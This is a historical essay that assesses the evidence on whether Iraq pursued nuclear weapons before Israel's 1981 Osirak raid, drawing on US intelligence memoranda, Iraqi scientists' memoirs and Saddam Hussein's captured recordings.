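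Reagan's officials knew little of this history when Israel struck. After Carter lost the election in November 1980, the White House became reluctant to keep Begin informed, for reasons Lewis could not discover. Lewis was told to report the December meeting only in a letter to Thomas Pickering, the assistant secretary of state handling the issue. He asked that someone brief the incoming administration carefully, but the exchanges with Begin lapsed. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* blames a breakdown in communication between Reagan's White House and the intelligence agencies. Lewis's account suggests the handover between presidents was at least as much to blame.

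### Looking for evidence after the raid

The Reagan administration condemned the attack, suspended deliveries of F-16s to Israel for a few months, and asked Israel what it had known. The embassy's second-ranking diplomat sought clarification from Saguy, the Israeli military intelligence chief who had opposed a strike. According to an archive's summary of the American situation report, *Pages 79-80 from Box 91139* (2023), Saguy described the target, the bombs and their effect, and explained that Israel had wanted to avoid radiation problems, but none of these points concerns the evidence for the strike.

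The United States separately asked Israel for the specific intelligence showing weapons work at Osirak, and got only the vague answer that Daragahi reports. Israel may have been protecting its sources. But it was facing condemnation from its most important ally, with which it had been sharing intelligence for months, so it had strong reason to produce good evidence if it had any. The reply makes it less likely that Israel had direct proof of a weapons program, but does not weaken the wider suspicion, which American officials already shared, that Iraq wanted a weapons option.

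On 13 June, Robert McFarlane, a senior State Department official, sent the department's intelligence bureau a list of questions in *Iraqi Nuclear Program* (McFarlane, 1981). He asked whether Iraq had sought equipment specially suited to making weapons material, whether its energy needs could justify research on reprocessing, and what evidence existed of underground facilities at Tuwaitha. He also asked whether American sources in Iraq were good enough to support confident judgments about decisions inside the country's atomic energy bureaucracy. This last question concerned the main weakness of the 1979 memorandum.

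Two days later, Douglas Feith of the National Security Council staff drafted a memorandum warning Reagan not to antagonize Israel by ignoring the earlier diplomacy. The memorandum dropped some of the earlier caution, which made Israel's case look stronger. Feith (1981), in *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*, wrote that Lewis had confirmed to Begin in December that the United States believed Iraq was seeking a nuclear weapons option, but he left out the statement that there was no hard evidence of an intention to build weapons. He also wrote that the reactor had been weeks from operating, whereas Lewis had written in his telegram only that it would be ready once more fuel arrived and workers installed it.

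In the passages Daragahi quotes, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote on 17 August 1981 that Iraq's nuclear research program had "aimed for a weapons option". It said the raid had temporarily set the program back by limiting Iraq's access to material and technical help, but might also have "heightened Iraq's interest in eventually acquiring a nuclear weapons capability".

This was a forecast made ten weeks after the attack, not a report that Saddam had ordered a bomb, either before the raid or in response to it. The bureau had some public evidence for it. Soon after the raid, Saddam had appealed for international help in giving the Arabs nuclear weapons to deter Israel. In an interagency assessment of 1 July, the CIA (1981) had observed that developing a nuclear weapons option was now part of public debate in the Middle East.

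### The CIA's assessment of June 1983

Two years after the raid, CIA analysts wrote in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* that they could "still see no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and knew of no group designing a weapon. They judged that Iraq's nuclear work had still been rudimentary a few months before the raid, and far behind Pakistan's. They thought Iraq's long-range ambitions probably included an eventual ability to build weapons, and that the attack, though a significant setback, had probably not changed those ambitions.

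The analysts listed several purchases and inquiries that suggested a weapons program. Iraq had sought very pure calcium metal, which chemists use to turn uranium or plutonium compounds into metal. It had also shown interest in powerful Japanese computers, enriching uranium with lasers, a medium-range missile and buying bomb material on the black market. The black-market interest is the hardest to explain innocently. The others had civilian or conventional military uses, and the analysts noted that uranium metal can serve as reactor fuel.

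The analysts thought that Iraq could not produce material for a weapon before the 1990s without significant new foreign help. Even then, it would need a large reactor from abroad, preferably one built to generate power. Shortly before the raid, Iraq had been discussing such a reactor with an Italian company, and had startled the Italians by asking for a commitment to build it. The design, which existed only as a prototype, ran on natural uranium and would have produced about 900 megawatts of heat, more than twenty times Osirak's power. The analysts thought it might give Iraq significant amounts of plutonium in nine or ten years. Another study, the CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Program*, also predicted that Iraq would look for a reactor better suited to making plutonium for weapons. On this view, Iraq would use Osirak to gain experience and a larger reactor to make the material for a bomb.

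The CIA's failure to find a program in 1983 is weak evidence that Iraq had none in 1981. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that the raid set off a covert program, the CIA missed its beginnings. Its analysts had noticed Iraq's interest in enrichment and its new attention to secrecy, but every route to a bomb that they thought might succeed by the early 1990s involved making plutonium in a reactor. Iraq instead put its main effort into enriching uranium.

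## What Iraq's nuclear scientists have said

In memoirs, press interviews and conversations with historians, several of Iraq's nuclear scientists have described work that American analysts in 1979 and 1983 had to infer from purchases and fragments of intelligence. The scientists disagree most sharply about when Iraq decided to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza wrote that Saddam ordered one in December 1979, eighteen months before the raid, but Imad Khadduri said the order came only after the raid.

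Most of this testimony appeared between 2000 and 2011, when Iraq's old weapons work was a current political issue. Testimony that the bomb effort dated from the 1970s strengthened the American case for invading in 2003, and testimony that blamed the raid for the effort strengthened the case against bombing Iran. Some of the scientists spoke first to Arabic newspapers. *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir*, by the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis (2005), lists those interviews alongside the memoirs.

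| Scientist | Position | Main testimony | Reasons for caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jafar Dhia Jafar | Senior adviser at Tuwaitha in 1979; later led the weapons program | Press and television interviews, 2004; memoir in Norwegian, 2005; interviews with scholars | Blaming the raid helps to justify his own later work |
| Hussain al-Shahristani | Senior scientist at Tuwaitha until December 1979 | Interview with a London Arabic newspaper, 2001; recollections in later books | Saddam's police tortured him, and he joined the opposition |
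| Khidhir Hamza | Joined the nuclear effort in 1972 | Article with David Albright, 1998; memoir and interview, 2000; American television, 2003 | Former colleagues dispute his role, and his account has changed |
| Imad Khadduri | Physicist at Tuwaitha | Interviews from 2003; memoir, 2004; joint book, 2011 | He campaigned against American claims about Iraqi weapons |
| Mahdi Obeidi | Later ran the centrifuge program | Memoir, 2004 | He wrote after Saddam's fall, about work he had led |
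| Dhafir Selbi and Zuhair Al-Chalabi | Scientists in the program of 1981 to 1991 | Book with Khadduri, 2011 | They wrote to rebut other scientists |

### Two prisoners and a request for a bomb

The scientists' best evidence that Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid comes from Jafar and Shahristani, both of whom his police had jailed. The American journalist Steve Coll (2024) tells their stories in *The Achilles Trap*. Jafar had a doctorate from Birmingham and was working at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, when Saddam called him home in late 1974. Shahristani had a doctorate from Toronto. The two were friends and had worked together in France on the purchase of the reactors.

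On 4 December 1979 the secret police arrested Shahristani at his office at Tuwaitha. He was a devout Shia with activist contacts, and Saddam's government feared that Iran's revolution would spread to Iraq's Shia majority. His interrogators tortured him for 22 days. They asked about Dawa, an outlawed Shia party, and about the sabotage of the reactor parts in France. They offered to free him if he named Jafar as a traitor. He refused, and a ruling-party court sentenced him to life at hard labor. Jafar wrote to Saddam twice on his behalf. On 16 January 1980 the intelligence service arrested Jafar too.

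That June the prison's director drove Jafar to see Barzan al-Tikriti, Saddam's half-brother and intelligence chief. By Jafar's account, Barzan told him Saddam wanted him to work toward a nuclear weapon. Jafar replied that he had no experience in the field, but he decided to cooperate. Guards moved him to a house by the Tigris, where an officer brought him books from the Tuwaitha library. He began with a 1951 study of how to separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and spent the following months studying the physics behind the first atomic bombs. The United States had donated many of the books in the 1950s to promote peaceful nuclear research.

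Around the same time, Barzan visited Shahristani in another guarded house. Barzan said a nuclear weapon would give Iraq "a long arm to reshape the map of the Middle East", and that a man unwilling to serve his country did not deserve to live. Shahristani refused anyway. He believed Saddam would use any such weapon on Iraqis first.

The two accounts support each other well. Neither man knew at the time what had happened to the other, and they made opposite choices. Jafar also had little reason to invent the request, since he otherwise presents the raid as the start of the quest for a bomb. Coll adds that Jafar's version fits other conversations Barzan had in this period and what he later wrote to Saddam. The two friends could have compared memories in later years, but their testimony still strongly suggests that Saddam wanted a bomb by the middle of 1980.

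Coll's account is much weaker evidence of an organized program. In it, Barzan mentioned no existing team, laboratory or budget that either man could join. He was asking prisoners to start the work, and the only result before the raid was that one physicist did some reading under guard. The CIA's October 1979 memorandum included a report that Jafar had already done weapons-related research, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Barzan eight months later. Jafar may have been trying to avoid the job, or the CIA's source may have overstated the significance of a feasibility study.

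These conversations also do not connect the bomb to Osirak. Jafar first read about enriching uranium, which would not have required the reactor. After the raid, Barzan did ask Shahristani whether the damage could be repaired, and sent his deputy with photographs. He may have hoped to get plutonium from the reactor, but any official might have asked the same question about such an expensive facility.

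Some retellings put Shahristani's refusal to build a bomb before his imprisonment. *Brighter Than the Baghdad Sun* (2000), by the British journalists Shyam Bhatia and Daniel McGrory, was an early source for both men's stories. The Washington Times said in its review of the book that Iraq had imprisoned and tortured Shahristani for not cooperating. Coll's introduction also puts the refusal first. If the police had arrested Shahristani in December 1979 for refusing, that would support Hamza's date for Saddam's order. But in Coll's detailed account, the interrogators asked about Dawa and sabotage, and the request for a bomb came months later.

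### Hamza against Khadduri

Hamza studied at American graduate schools, then returned home to pay off his university debts by teaching. According to Middle East Quarterly's *Saddam's Bombmaker* (2002), a review of his memoir, he joined the nuclear effort in 1972 for the professional challenge and did not take the prospect of a bomb seriously. By his own account, he was working directly for Saddam by 1981.

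Khadduri, who had a master's degree from the University of Michigan, was also at Tuwaitha and witnessed the raid. The two men's accounts of Iraq differ sharply.

| | Hamza | Khadduri |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons work before June 1981 | A plan to make plutonium from the early 1970s, and a direct order from Saddam in December 1979 | Some "dabbling", but no order to make a bomb |
| Osirak's purpose | A source of plutonium for a weapon | A research reactor that its designers had made unsuitable for producing bomb plutonium |
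| Chance of evading inspectors | Iraqis thought they could do it (1998); it was difficult (2003) | The idea was "delusional" |
| After the raid | Saddam no longer had to worry about the NPT | A political decision to build a bomb, with unlimited resources |

Hamza's order of December 1979 has long been repeated in the literature, partly because Reiter states it as fact, though his only source is Hamza's memoir. Reiter also cites the remark about an "Arab atomic weapon" that congressional researchers could not trace. His claim that Iraq had a weapons program before the raid is therefore less well supported than it looks.

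Hamza's statements about the reactor shifted. In the 1998 article, he and Albright wrote that Iraqis had expected to remove undeclared uranium between inspections and to defeat the cameras by some unspecified method. In a November 2000 interview, he said that IAEA restrictions had been so tight that Iraq decided to build a small secret reactor instead. On CNN in February 2003, he conceded that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor" and said it could have made much less than a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. These statements do not flatly contradict one another, because officials could have wrongly believed in 1979 that cheating would be easy. But Hamza also claimed that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid. Reiter points out that this would have required faster progress on weapon design from a much smaller staff with much less money.

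Hamza's memoir also implies that Iraq was planning the secret reactor by 1981, but Iraqi officials told inspectors that the project began in 1985. He is the only source Reiter gives for the story that a guidance transmitter was found in Osirak's wreckage and that French technicians had tried to keep a colleague away from the site on the day of the raid. If this were true, some of the French would have known about the attack in advance.

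Several people attacked Hamza's credibility. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ran the weapons program in its last years and defected in 1995. He told UN officials that some of Hamza's documents were fakes and that Hamza was a "professional liar". Khadduri and the former inspector Scott Ritter said that Hamza had done little weapons research. Albright's criticism is the most damaging because he had worked closely and published with Hamza. He concluded that Hamza had "started exaggerating his experiences in Iraq". Hamza's defenders included Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, and James Woolsey, a former CIA director, but neither had first-hand knowledge of the Iraqi program.

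Kamel is a poor judge of Hamza's character, and most of the criticism of Hamza concerns his own importance rather than what Saddam said in 1979. Hamza's date is more plausible because Iraqi scientists calculated Osirak's maximum plutonium output in the second half of that year, which suggests that someone wanted to know it, and because Barzan was asking for a bomb by the following summer. But if Saddam had just ordered his scientists to build a bomb, he would have had good reason to stop his police from arresting Shahristani and Jafar. Barzan told Shahristani that Saddam was upset to learn of his arrest, but Barzan was trying to win him over. Saddam may well have told some scientists around then that he wanted a weapon, but Hamza's memoir is not enough to show that he issued a formal order, let alone that anyone organized a program to carry it out.

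Khadduri's account has problems too. In an anniversary interview with the BBC, reported by Israel National News, he said that the "political decision ordering us to make the bomb" came after the attack. He could have said this in good faith, not knowing that Barzan had secretly approached two prisoners a year before the attack. His technical arguments against Osirak are uneven. Those about French supervision and Iraq's limited fuel are well supported. But he also argued that the core's special design for Caramel fuel ruled out making plutonium efficiently, which is a strange argument, since Iraq had refused Caramel.

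### Obeidi and the 2011 account

Obeidi's position is harder to classify. He doubted Osirak's output, but he also wrote in his memoir of "a mismatch between idea and reality". The phrase suggests that some Iraqis did have the idea of using the reactor for a bomb, but it does not show how senior they were or whether they had acted on it.

Selbi, Al-Chalabi and Khadduri self-published *Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* in 2011. According to Musings on Iraq's *Review Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* (2024), they were responding to two other scientists, presumably Hamza and Obeidi, whose books they thought were full of misinformation meant to support American claims. The three come across as patriots who were proud of their work but frustrated by poor coordination and Kamel's interference. Their title dates the program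 from 1981, which agrees with Khadduri's earlier statements but adds little independent support because he edited the book.

The scientists describe a decade of secret bomb work in technical detail, so they were not trying to make Iraq look innocent. But they had a reason to play down any weapons work before the raid. A program that began afterward would make them patriots responding to an attack, while an earlier start would mean they had been helping to break a treaty and telling inspectors that Tuwaitha was peaceful.

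In *Osirak Revisited*, Jeffrey Lewis (2005) wrote that the scientists were unanimous that Osirak was not part of a secret weapons program. That overstates their agreement, since Hamza disagreed. Lewis also wrote that they all dated the secret enrichment effort to the days immediately after the raid. This is more accurate, although Jafar had been reading about enrichment for a year by then and did not get his instructions until September. Lewis suggested that the raid probably turned a "virtual" bomb program into a real one, which fits the testimony better than either claim of unanimity.

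### Jafar's meeting with Saddam in September 1981

Jafar was still under house arrest when Israel attacked. He recalled that the raid "destroyed all my scientific hopes and aspirations", and he promised himself that he would help create a new nuclear program. Many of his colleagues were just as angry. One, who was training in France at the time, compared the loss to having a child murdered. Khadduri remembered that "our vengeance was way up". This anger may explain why scientists who had joined a civilian program were willing to work on a bomb, but it also gave them an honorable way to explain that work afterward.

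Over the summer, Jafar let it be known that he would return to work. In September, Barzan took him to Saddam's office in the Republican Palace. Saddam said he had been concerned for Jafar's safety. Jafar never got any other explanation for his detention, which had lasted about twenty months. Saddam then spoke bitterly about the raid and, in Coll's account, said that Iraq must build an alternative nuclear program with its own people and have a nuclear weapon to deter Israel and its backers. He told Barzan to give Jafar everything he asked for.

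Reiter, who had parts of Jafar's Norwegian memoir translated, quotes the conversation differently. In his version, Saddam asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, stressed that Iraq must build its weapon in secret, and said, "From today, that's our goal." The exact words are unreliable, because Jafar was recalling them more than twenty years later and they have since been translated. But the substance is the same in both versions, and Reiter also cites the memoirs of Khadduri and Hamza, who agreed on very little else, for the episode.

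Barzan had been asking for a bomb in Saddam's name since 1980, so "from today" cannot mean that Saddam had never wanted one before. In September 1981 Jafar gained his freedom, a direct mandate from the president and a promise of resources. By his account, he had none of these before the raid.

Jafar is also supposed to have persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT by arguing that leaving would look like a confession and that Iraq could learn to deceive the inspectors from inside the treaty. Reiter takes this from *Brighter Than the Baghdad Sun*, a book whose sourcing The Washington Times called vague and which recreates Saddam's private meetings word for word. Coll, however, reports that Jafar thought Iraq should never have signed the treaty, and that he admired India and Pakistan for accepting inspections at some imported reactors while running other nuclear work without them. Iraq did stay in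 the treaty, so Jafar may have given some such advice, but the book's version of what he said is weak evidence.

Jafar told the BBC in 2004 that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear weapons effort in 1991 and never restarted it, according to OODA Loop's *Iraq Gave Up on Nukes in 1991, Had No WMD*. He was well placed to know, though he had an obvious interest in saying so after the invasion. He proved right, as the American-led search of Iraq found no nuclear weapons.

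### Braut-Hegghammer's account of the years before the raid

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, interviewed Jafar and other Iraqi scientists after 2003. In her account, Iraq before the raid had a leader interested in a nuclear option and a growing civilian program that might one day have supported it, but almost nothing connected the two. The National Interest quotes her description of the momentum toward a weapons option as "inconsistent at best". In her view, Saddam had not secured the basic organization or budget for a weapons option. Ramberg's Arms Control Association article quotes her describing a program in "drift" on the eve of the raid. She argued that to pursue a weapon seriously, Iraq needed steadier political direction and larger facilities that inspectors did not oversee. Ramberg thought that the two physicists' arrests and the war with Iran had made a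 dysfunctional program worse.

She contrasted Iraq's efforts before and after the raid most clearly in a May 2010 Huffington Post article, which Media Matters quotes. She wrote that before the raid Iraq had not begun to act on Saddam's ambition "in a serious or determined manner", and that in September 1981 it set up a secret program with its own organization and staff, ample funding and a clear mandate from Saddam. If she is right, Iraq had no weapons program in the strict sense in June 1981.

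Her position is less absolute than it sometimes sounds. According to the summary of her 2011 article, the raid triggered a program that had not existed before. But *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) quotes her conclusion as describing a "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts to get nuclear weapons, which implies that some efforts already existed. Both statements can be true if those earlier efforts were scattered and unorganized. Jafar's reading under house arrest would count as one of them.

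In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, an article introducing her book *Unclear Physics*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) later tried to explain how a dictator could want a bomb for years and fail to organize one. She argued that such leaders weaken their own state institutions so that nobody can challenge them, which leaves them without the means to plan and supervise a complicated technical project. Saddam knew no nuclear science, and his scientists told him only what suited them. They did not always know what he wanted, and most of the time they ran the program without interference from him. Most of the article's examples come from after 1981, but the pattern also fits the earlier years. Even if Saddam told Hamza's colleagues to build a bomb in December 1979, there might have been very little to show for it eighteen months later.

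Braut-Hegghammer also gives the scientists a more active role in 1981 than Jafar does. She calls them "nuclear entrepreneurs" who used the raid to persuade Saddam to set up a weapons program. In Jafar's version, Saddam gives the instruction and Jafar says he will try his best. Both accounts could be true, because Jafar had signaled his willingness before the meeting, but he might prefer to remember being told to work on a bomb.

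Her evidence leaves some room for disagreement about Osirak's purpose. A 2012 commentary that drew on her work, published by the American think tank CNAS, said that by the late 1970s Saddam thought Iraq should have nuclear weapons at some point and hoped the reactor would help. That is compatible with the scientists' denials that they planned to misuse it, since Saddam could have had this hope without ever instructing the reactor's staff to act on it.

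### How far the testimony can be checked

Scholars and journalists have tested the interviews against other evidence. Braut-Hegghammer spent about a decade collecting material in archives and in the field, and compared what officials, managers and scientists each knew at the time. Coll obtained several hundred transcripts, recordings and sets of documents from Saddam's government, and a fact-checker went back to the people interviewed. These methods work best for meetings that more than one person remembered or wrote about, such as Barzan's approaches in 1980.

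Accounts of Saddam's 1985 meeting with his senior nuclear officials agree that someone made him a rash promise with a deadline of 1990, but they differ on who made it and what it was. According to Musings on Iraq, the 2011 book says that one director promised him a bomb, which shocked colleagues whose work was still theoretical. In Braut-Hegghammer's version, the leading scientists promised a major breakthrough without saying what it would be. There is little reason to expect more precision about an order that Saddam may have given in 1979, for which there is only one witness, whose account is disputed.

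Iraq's official statements are worse evidence than the memoirs. The government denied until 1995 that it had ever had a nuclear weapons program, according to the Arms Control Association. According to the 2011 book, the scientists wanted to tell inspectors everything after the 1991 war, but Kamel forbade it and had the army hide their papers and equipment. The scientists' statements to inspectors in those years are therefore a poor guide to what they knew.

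The hardest claim to establish from interviews is that no weapons organization existed before the raid. Saddam's government kept its projects separate, so a scientist at Tuwaitha might not have heard of a small group working elsewhere. Jafar, the most important witness, was in custody for almost seventeen months before the attack and could not have seen what his colleagues were doing. Still, it would have been odd for Iraq to build a serious bomb program without Jafar, whom Saddam wanted to lead one, and even odder for Barzan to keep visiting him without mentioning it.

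None of these men could report decisions Saddam had not told them about. Before September 1981, Jafar had met him only once, on a brief ceremonial visit.

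## What Saddam Hussein's recorded meetings show

Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American troops captured several thousand hours of the recordings in and around Baghdad in 2003. In some of them he discusses nuclear weapons or the need for a deterrent. Because these recordings don't depend on what people remembered twenty years later, they are the best evidence of what he wanted before the raid, but they are much weaker evidence of what he had ordered anyone to do.

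### The captured records

Woods, Palkki and colleagues published translated excerpts from Saddam's recordings in *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (2010), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government. From summaries of more than 7,000 audio files, they picked about 2,300 recordings in which Saddam played a significant part, narrowed these to about 900 on national security, and printed excerpts from 87. They warned that other editors would have chosen differently, and that any selection might suggest a story that the full collection would not support.

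The tapes run from late 1976 to 2003, but they cover the years before the raid thinly. Their number rises sharply only after January 1981, when Saddam told his staff to record all telephone conversations. Iraqi officials later spent years hiding and destroying papers on weapons of mass destruction, and Saddam seems to have held some of his most sensitive weapons discussions one-on-one, without a recorder. The sound is often poor, many speakers are unidentified, and many dates are estimates. Saddam's advisers probably knew he was recording them, and he may have wanted the tapes as a monument to himself, so speakers may have been performing to some extent even in private meetings.

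Scholars could use the records for only a few years. The National Defense University in Washington opened a research center for them in 2010. Its historians transcribed and translated about 200 hours of audio before the center closed in 2015 for lack of money, according to Coll's request to the Pentagon for the records (2019). The collection was closed to researchers when Coll made the request. Some files are online, but they can be hard to date. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting presided by Saddam Hussein and Iraqi Officials*, the participants discussed the Arabs' potential to develop nuclear weapons. The archive gives no date for the meeting, and Coll's request places it between the day of the raid and 1988.

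### The argument that Saddam wanted the bomb for offense

Many scholars think governments seek nuclear weapons mainly to defend themselves. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, used the captured records to argue that Saddam was different. They accept that he thought a bomb would make Iraq safer, but conclude that its main attraction for him was offensive. As they reconstruct it, his reasoning went like this:

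1. Arab armies would attack Israel to recover the land it had captured in 1967.
2. Israel would threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the Arabs would have to stop.
3. If Iraq had a bomb too, it could answer with the same threat, and neither side would dare to use one.
4. The war would go on with conventional weapons, and the Arabs would win a long one because they had more people and larger economies.

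Saddam came closest to stating all this in a lecture at al-Bakr University on 3 June 1978 (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Transcript of a Speech Given by Saddam Hussein*, 2013). *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?*, Brands's essay on the same records for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, quotes the key passage. Saddam told military officials that Israel would threaten the Arabs with an atomic bomb as soon as they deployed, and that they would have to stop if they had no bomb of their own. If they had one, he said, they could "make the conventional armies fight without using the atom". He added that an Arab bomb would finish Israel off, while an Israeli bomb would not finish the Arabs.

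Brands found that Saddam's stated aim in a war with Israel was sometimes to destroy it, but more often to force it back to its pre-1967 borders. Dore Gold, a former Israeli diplomat, describes one version of the war plan in Israel Hayom's *Lessons for Israel from Captured Iraqi Nuclear Documents*. Ten Iraqi divisions would lead the attack, with Syrian and possibly Jordanian forces. Saddam raised the idea with Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad.

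Brands also calls Saddam an amateur strategist who never worked out how to supply so many divisions far from home, or why Israel would assume that an army attacking the Golan Heights meant to stop there. But he notes that poor planning did not prevent Saddam from invading Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. That is a good reason to take Saddam's ambitions seriously, but the comparison is limited because he already had an army that he could send across a border within days, while Iraq had neither the material for a bomb nor an organization to build one.

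### The meeting of 27 March 1979

The best-known recording dates from the day after Egypt signed its peace treaty with Israel. After discussing how to punish Egypt and any Arab government that sided with it, Saddam, still formally Iraq's second-in-command, described the war he envisioned against Israel. He said it would last at least twelve months, with the Arabs advancing a few meters at a time and prepared to lose 50,000 men. The plan required pressing "our Soviet friends" to understand Iraq's need for "one weapon", which Iraq would hold back unless Israel attacked civilian sites in Iraq or Syria. Saddam said this would ensure the Arabs could fight a long war and "drown the enemy with rivers of blood".

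Brands writes that Saddam was asking for a nuclear weapon, and Woods and colleagues present the passage the same way. But in the full transcript, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Revolutionary Command Council Meeting after the Baghdad Conference of 1979*, Saddam never says what the weapon is. A missile able to reach Israeli cities would also fit his description. The audio has a three-minute gap shortly before the passage, so he may have named the weapon then.

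The nuclear reading is still more likely, because Saddam had given a bomb much the same role in his lecture ten months earlier. In a recording from about late 1981, he also told ministers that around the beginning of 1979 Iraq had asked "some friendly countries" for a type of weapon that would make Israel hesitate to attack. The discussion was about nuclear attack and deterrence, but he again did not name the weapon, and Woods and colleagues consider it unclear whether Iraq had sought nuclear arms from its allies. If he meant a bomb, he was being unrealistic, because the Soviet Union had promised under the NPT not to give nuclear weapons to anyone.

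The archive's title calls this a meeting of the Revolutionary Command Council, Iraq's top decision-making body, but the translator noticed that people from other Arab countries were taking part, at least one of them with a Palestinian accent. These participants had been urging Saddam to take the lead against Egypt and reject any settlement with Israel, so he had reason to sound warlike. But he also told them that war with Israel would not come that year or in the next five years, and that an immediate attack on the Golan would end with the Arab tanks destroyed. He presented the weapon as one of several things the Arabs needed before going to war. Another was an Iraqi army stationed in Syria, which depended on a planned union of the two countries that soon collapsed.

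Later in the meeting, Saddam imagined the Arabs reaching the Sea of Galilee and the Americans threatening them with an atomic bomb. He would then stop there and wait for a better moment. So even in his own scenario, having a nuclear weapon of its own would not have freed Iraq from American nuclear pressure.

In the surviving audio of this meeting, Saddam did not mention Osirak, any other reactor, Iraqi scientists, plutonium or enrichment. He may have avoided the subject because foreigners were present, or discussed it during the gap in the recording. But he was telling his allies what the war would require, and the only source he named for the weapon was the Soviet Union. This suggests that he did not expect Iraq to make a bomb soon, although he could have hoped for Soviet help and still counted on the reactor in the longer run.

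### What he said in 1980 and 1981

On 16 September 1980, six days before he invaded Iran, Saddam told a meeting that if he controlled the Arabs' combined capabilities, he would order Begin to announce the return of the land taken in 1967 and only then hold a discussion. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted passage, but his remark fits Brands and Palkki's view that he wanted military power to coerce Israel.

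In another recording, made between September 1980 and November 1981, Saddam said that Iraq's enemies would have to hit it with an atomic bomb before 1985, because after that they would be unable to. Woods and colleagues think he may have been hinting that Iraq would have its own bomb by then. That is plausible, since a bomb would be the most obvious deterrent to a nuclear attack. But he was talking about Iraq's development in general, which he compared to an unfinished building with only its posts up. The recording may also have been made after the raid, in which case he cannot have been counting on Osirak as it was before the raid.

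According to Iraqi documents, Saddam turned down an offer of uranium from unidentified people in March 1981, shortly before the raid, because he feared an Israeli trap. His refusal shows that there were risks he would not take to get uranium, but it does not show that he lacked interest in a bomb.

Soon after the raid, in a recording probably from mid-June, Saddam told his advisers that Begin was not really afraid of an Iraqi atomic bomb. He said Iraq's scientific and social progress had kept Begin awake for two years. He predicted that Israel would go on to demand that Arab schools stop teaching physics and chemistry, and that Arab countries replace their kings and presidents. He also suspected that a foreign government had helped Israel, because Israeli pilots had reportedly trained for months to attack under cover of the war with Iran, and he thought Mossad alone could not have known that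 the war would last that long.

In a recording from about late 1981, Saddam called the reactor "a dear fruit that we labored very hard to harvest" and said its loss was painful but not a surprise. Most of the discussion was about surviving a nuclear attack on Baghdad, which he considered a strong possibility. His housing minister reported that Iraq had finished 35 shelters for 1,500 people each. Saddam wanted gas masks for the whole population, so that Israel could not use the fear of such weapons to blackmail Iraq. He also said Iraq needed a "deterrent capability" even if the whole world resisted it.

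These remarks complicate the argument that he wanted a bomb mainly for offense. In March 1979 he wanted the weapon for a war that the Arabs would start. By late 1981 he was describing what seems to be the same request to friendly governments as a way to protect Iraq's oil and industry from Israeli air raids. He may have changed his explanation because Israel had just carried out such a raid, or he may have had both purposes all along. Brands and Palkki allow for both. The statements from before the raid support their emphasis on offense better than the later ones do, and they matter more for judging Israel's decision.

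### Why his talk is a poor guide to the program

In the published excerpts from after the raid, Saddam treats Osirak as a scientific achievement, not a lost source of bombs. This is weak support for the Iraqi scientists who called it a civilian reactor. He said in the June recording that Iraq had a duty to explain Israel's motives to the world, so he may have been rehearsing a public argument. In the excerpt from late 1981, he doesn't mention a weapons program to his ministers, although he had recently ordered a secret one if Jafar's account and the estimated date are both right. If so, he could also have left out a plan to misuse the reactor.

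According to Gold, the records show Saddam discussing nuclear weapons from 1978 until the raid and then hardly at all for seven or eight years. Gold takes this silence as a sign that Saddam's obsession had ended. But Iraq was secretly working on a bomb for much of that time, and far more recordings survive from those years than from the 1970s. Saddam therefore seems to have talked about the bomb more freely before he had an organized program than while he had one. Secrecy would explain this well, since a leader has less to hide when he only wants a bomb.

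Saddam's way of governing helps explain how he could want a bomb for so long without a plan to get one. At The Washington Institute in September 2010, the historian Amatzia Baram said that Saddam's advisers thought they would survive only by never giving him bad news, so there was little real debate. In the March 1979 meeting, nobody asked why Moscow would agree or what Iraq would do if it refused. This fits Braut-Hegghammer's finding, from her interviews with the scientists, that the program drifted. The recordings also show that Saddam had worked out what he wanted a bomb for by June 1978, two years before his half-brother asked two jailed physicists to work on one.

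But Saddam's habit of acting alone also makes his wishes matter more than those of a leader who has to persuade a cabinet. Baram pointed out that Saddam told his leadership council about the invasion of Kuwait only four hours before his troops crossed the border. An outsider in 1981 could not safely have ruled out that a vague ambition would become a definite plan.

### What the recordings add to Israel's case

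Israel was right that Saddam wanted a nuclear weapon and that he had Israel in mind. Begin's government supported this claim with quotations that were partly false or taken out of context, but the 1978 lecture is better evidence than any of them. Raad Hamdani, an Iraqi officer and later one of Saddam's more trusted generals, recalled that Saddam said in many meetings that he could eliminate Israel. This makes it harder to dismiss his threats as meant only to impress the Arab public.

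Brands goes further, arguing that Saddam makes the case for preventive action "far more persuasively than Israel's own officials could have done". This is a fair judgment of how dangerous a nuclear-armed Saddam would have been, but it is less convincing as a defense of bombing Osirak in June 1981, because the case for the bombing also depended on whether the reactor could have given him a bomb, and how soon. Saddam addressed neither question in the lecture passage or the surviving audio of the 1979 meeting, and he never described a team building a weapon.

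Begin warned of another Holocaust, whereas Saddam spoke of keeping the weapon in reserve while conventional armies fought. Israel would have had little reason to find this reassuring, because Saddam was planning for a year of heavy fighting and his plan would work only if each side correctly judged, during the war, what would make the other use its bomb.

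## Whether the raid delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when an American-led coalition went to war with it in January 1991, and many politicians have credited the 1981 raid. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the attack had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, thought the delay was just long enough to stop Saddam from ever getting a bomb. Reiter quotes both men, but he and several other scholars think the raid did little to slow Iraq down and may have brought a bomb closer.

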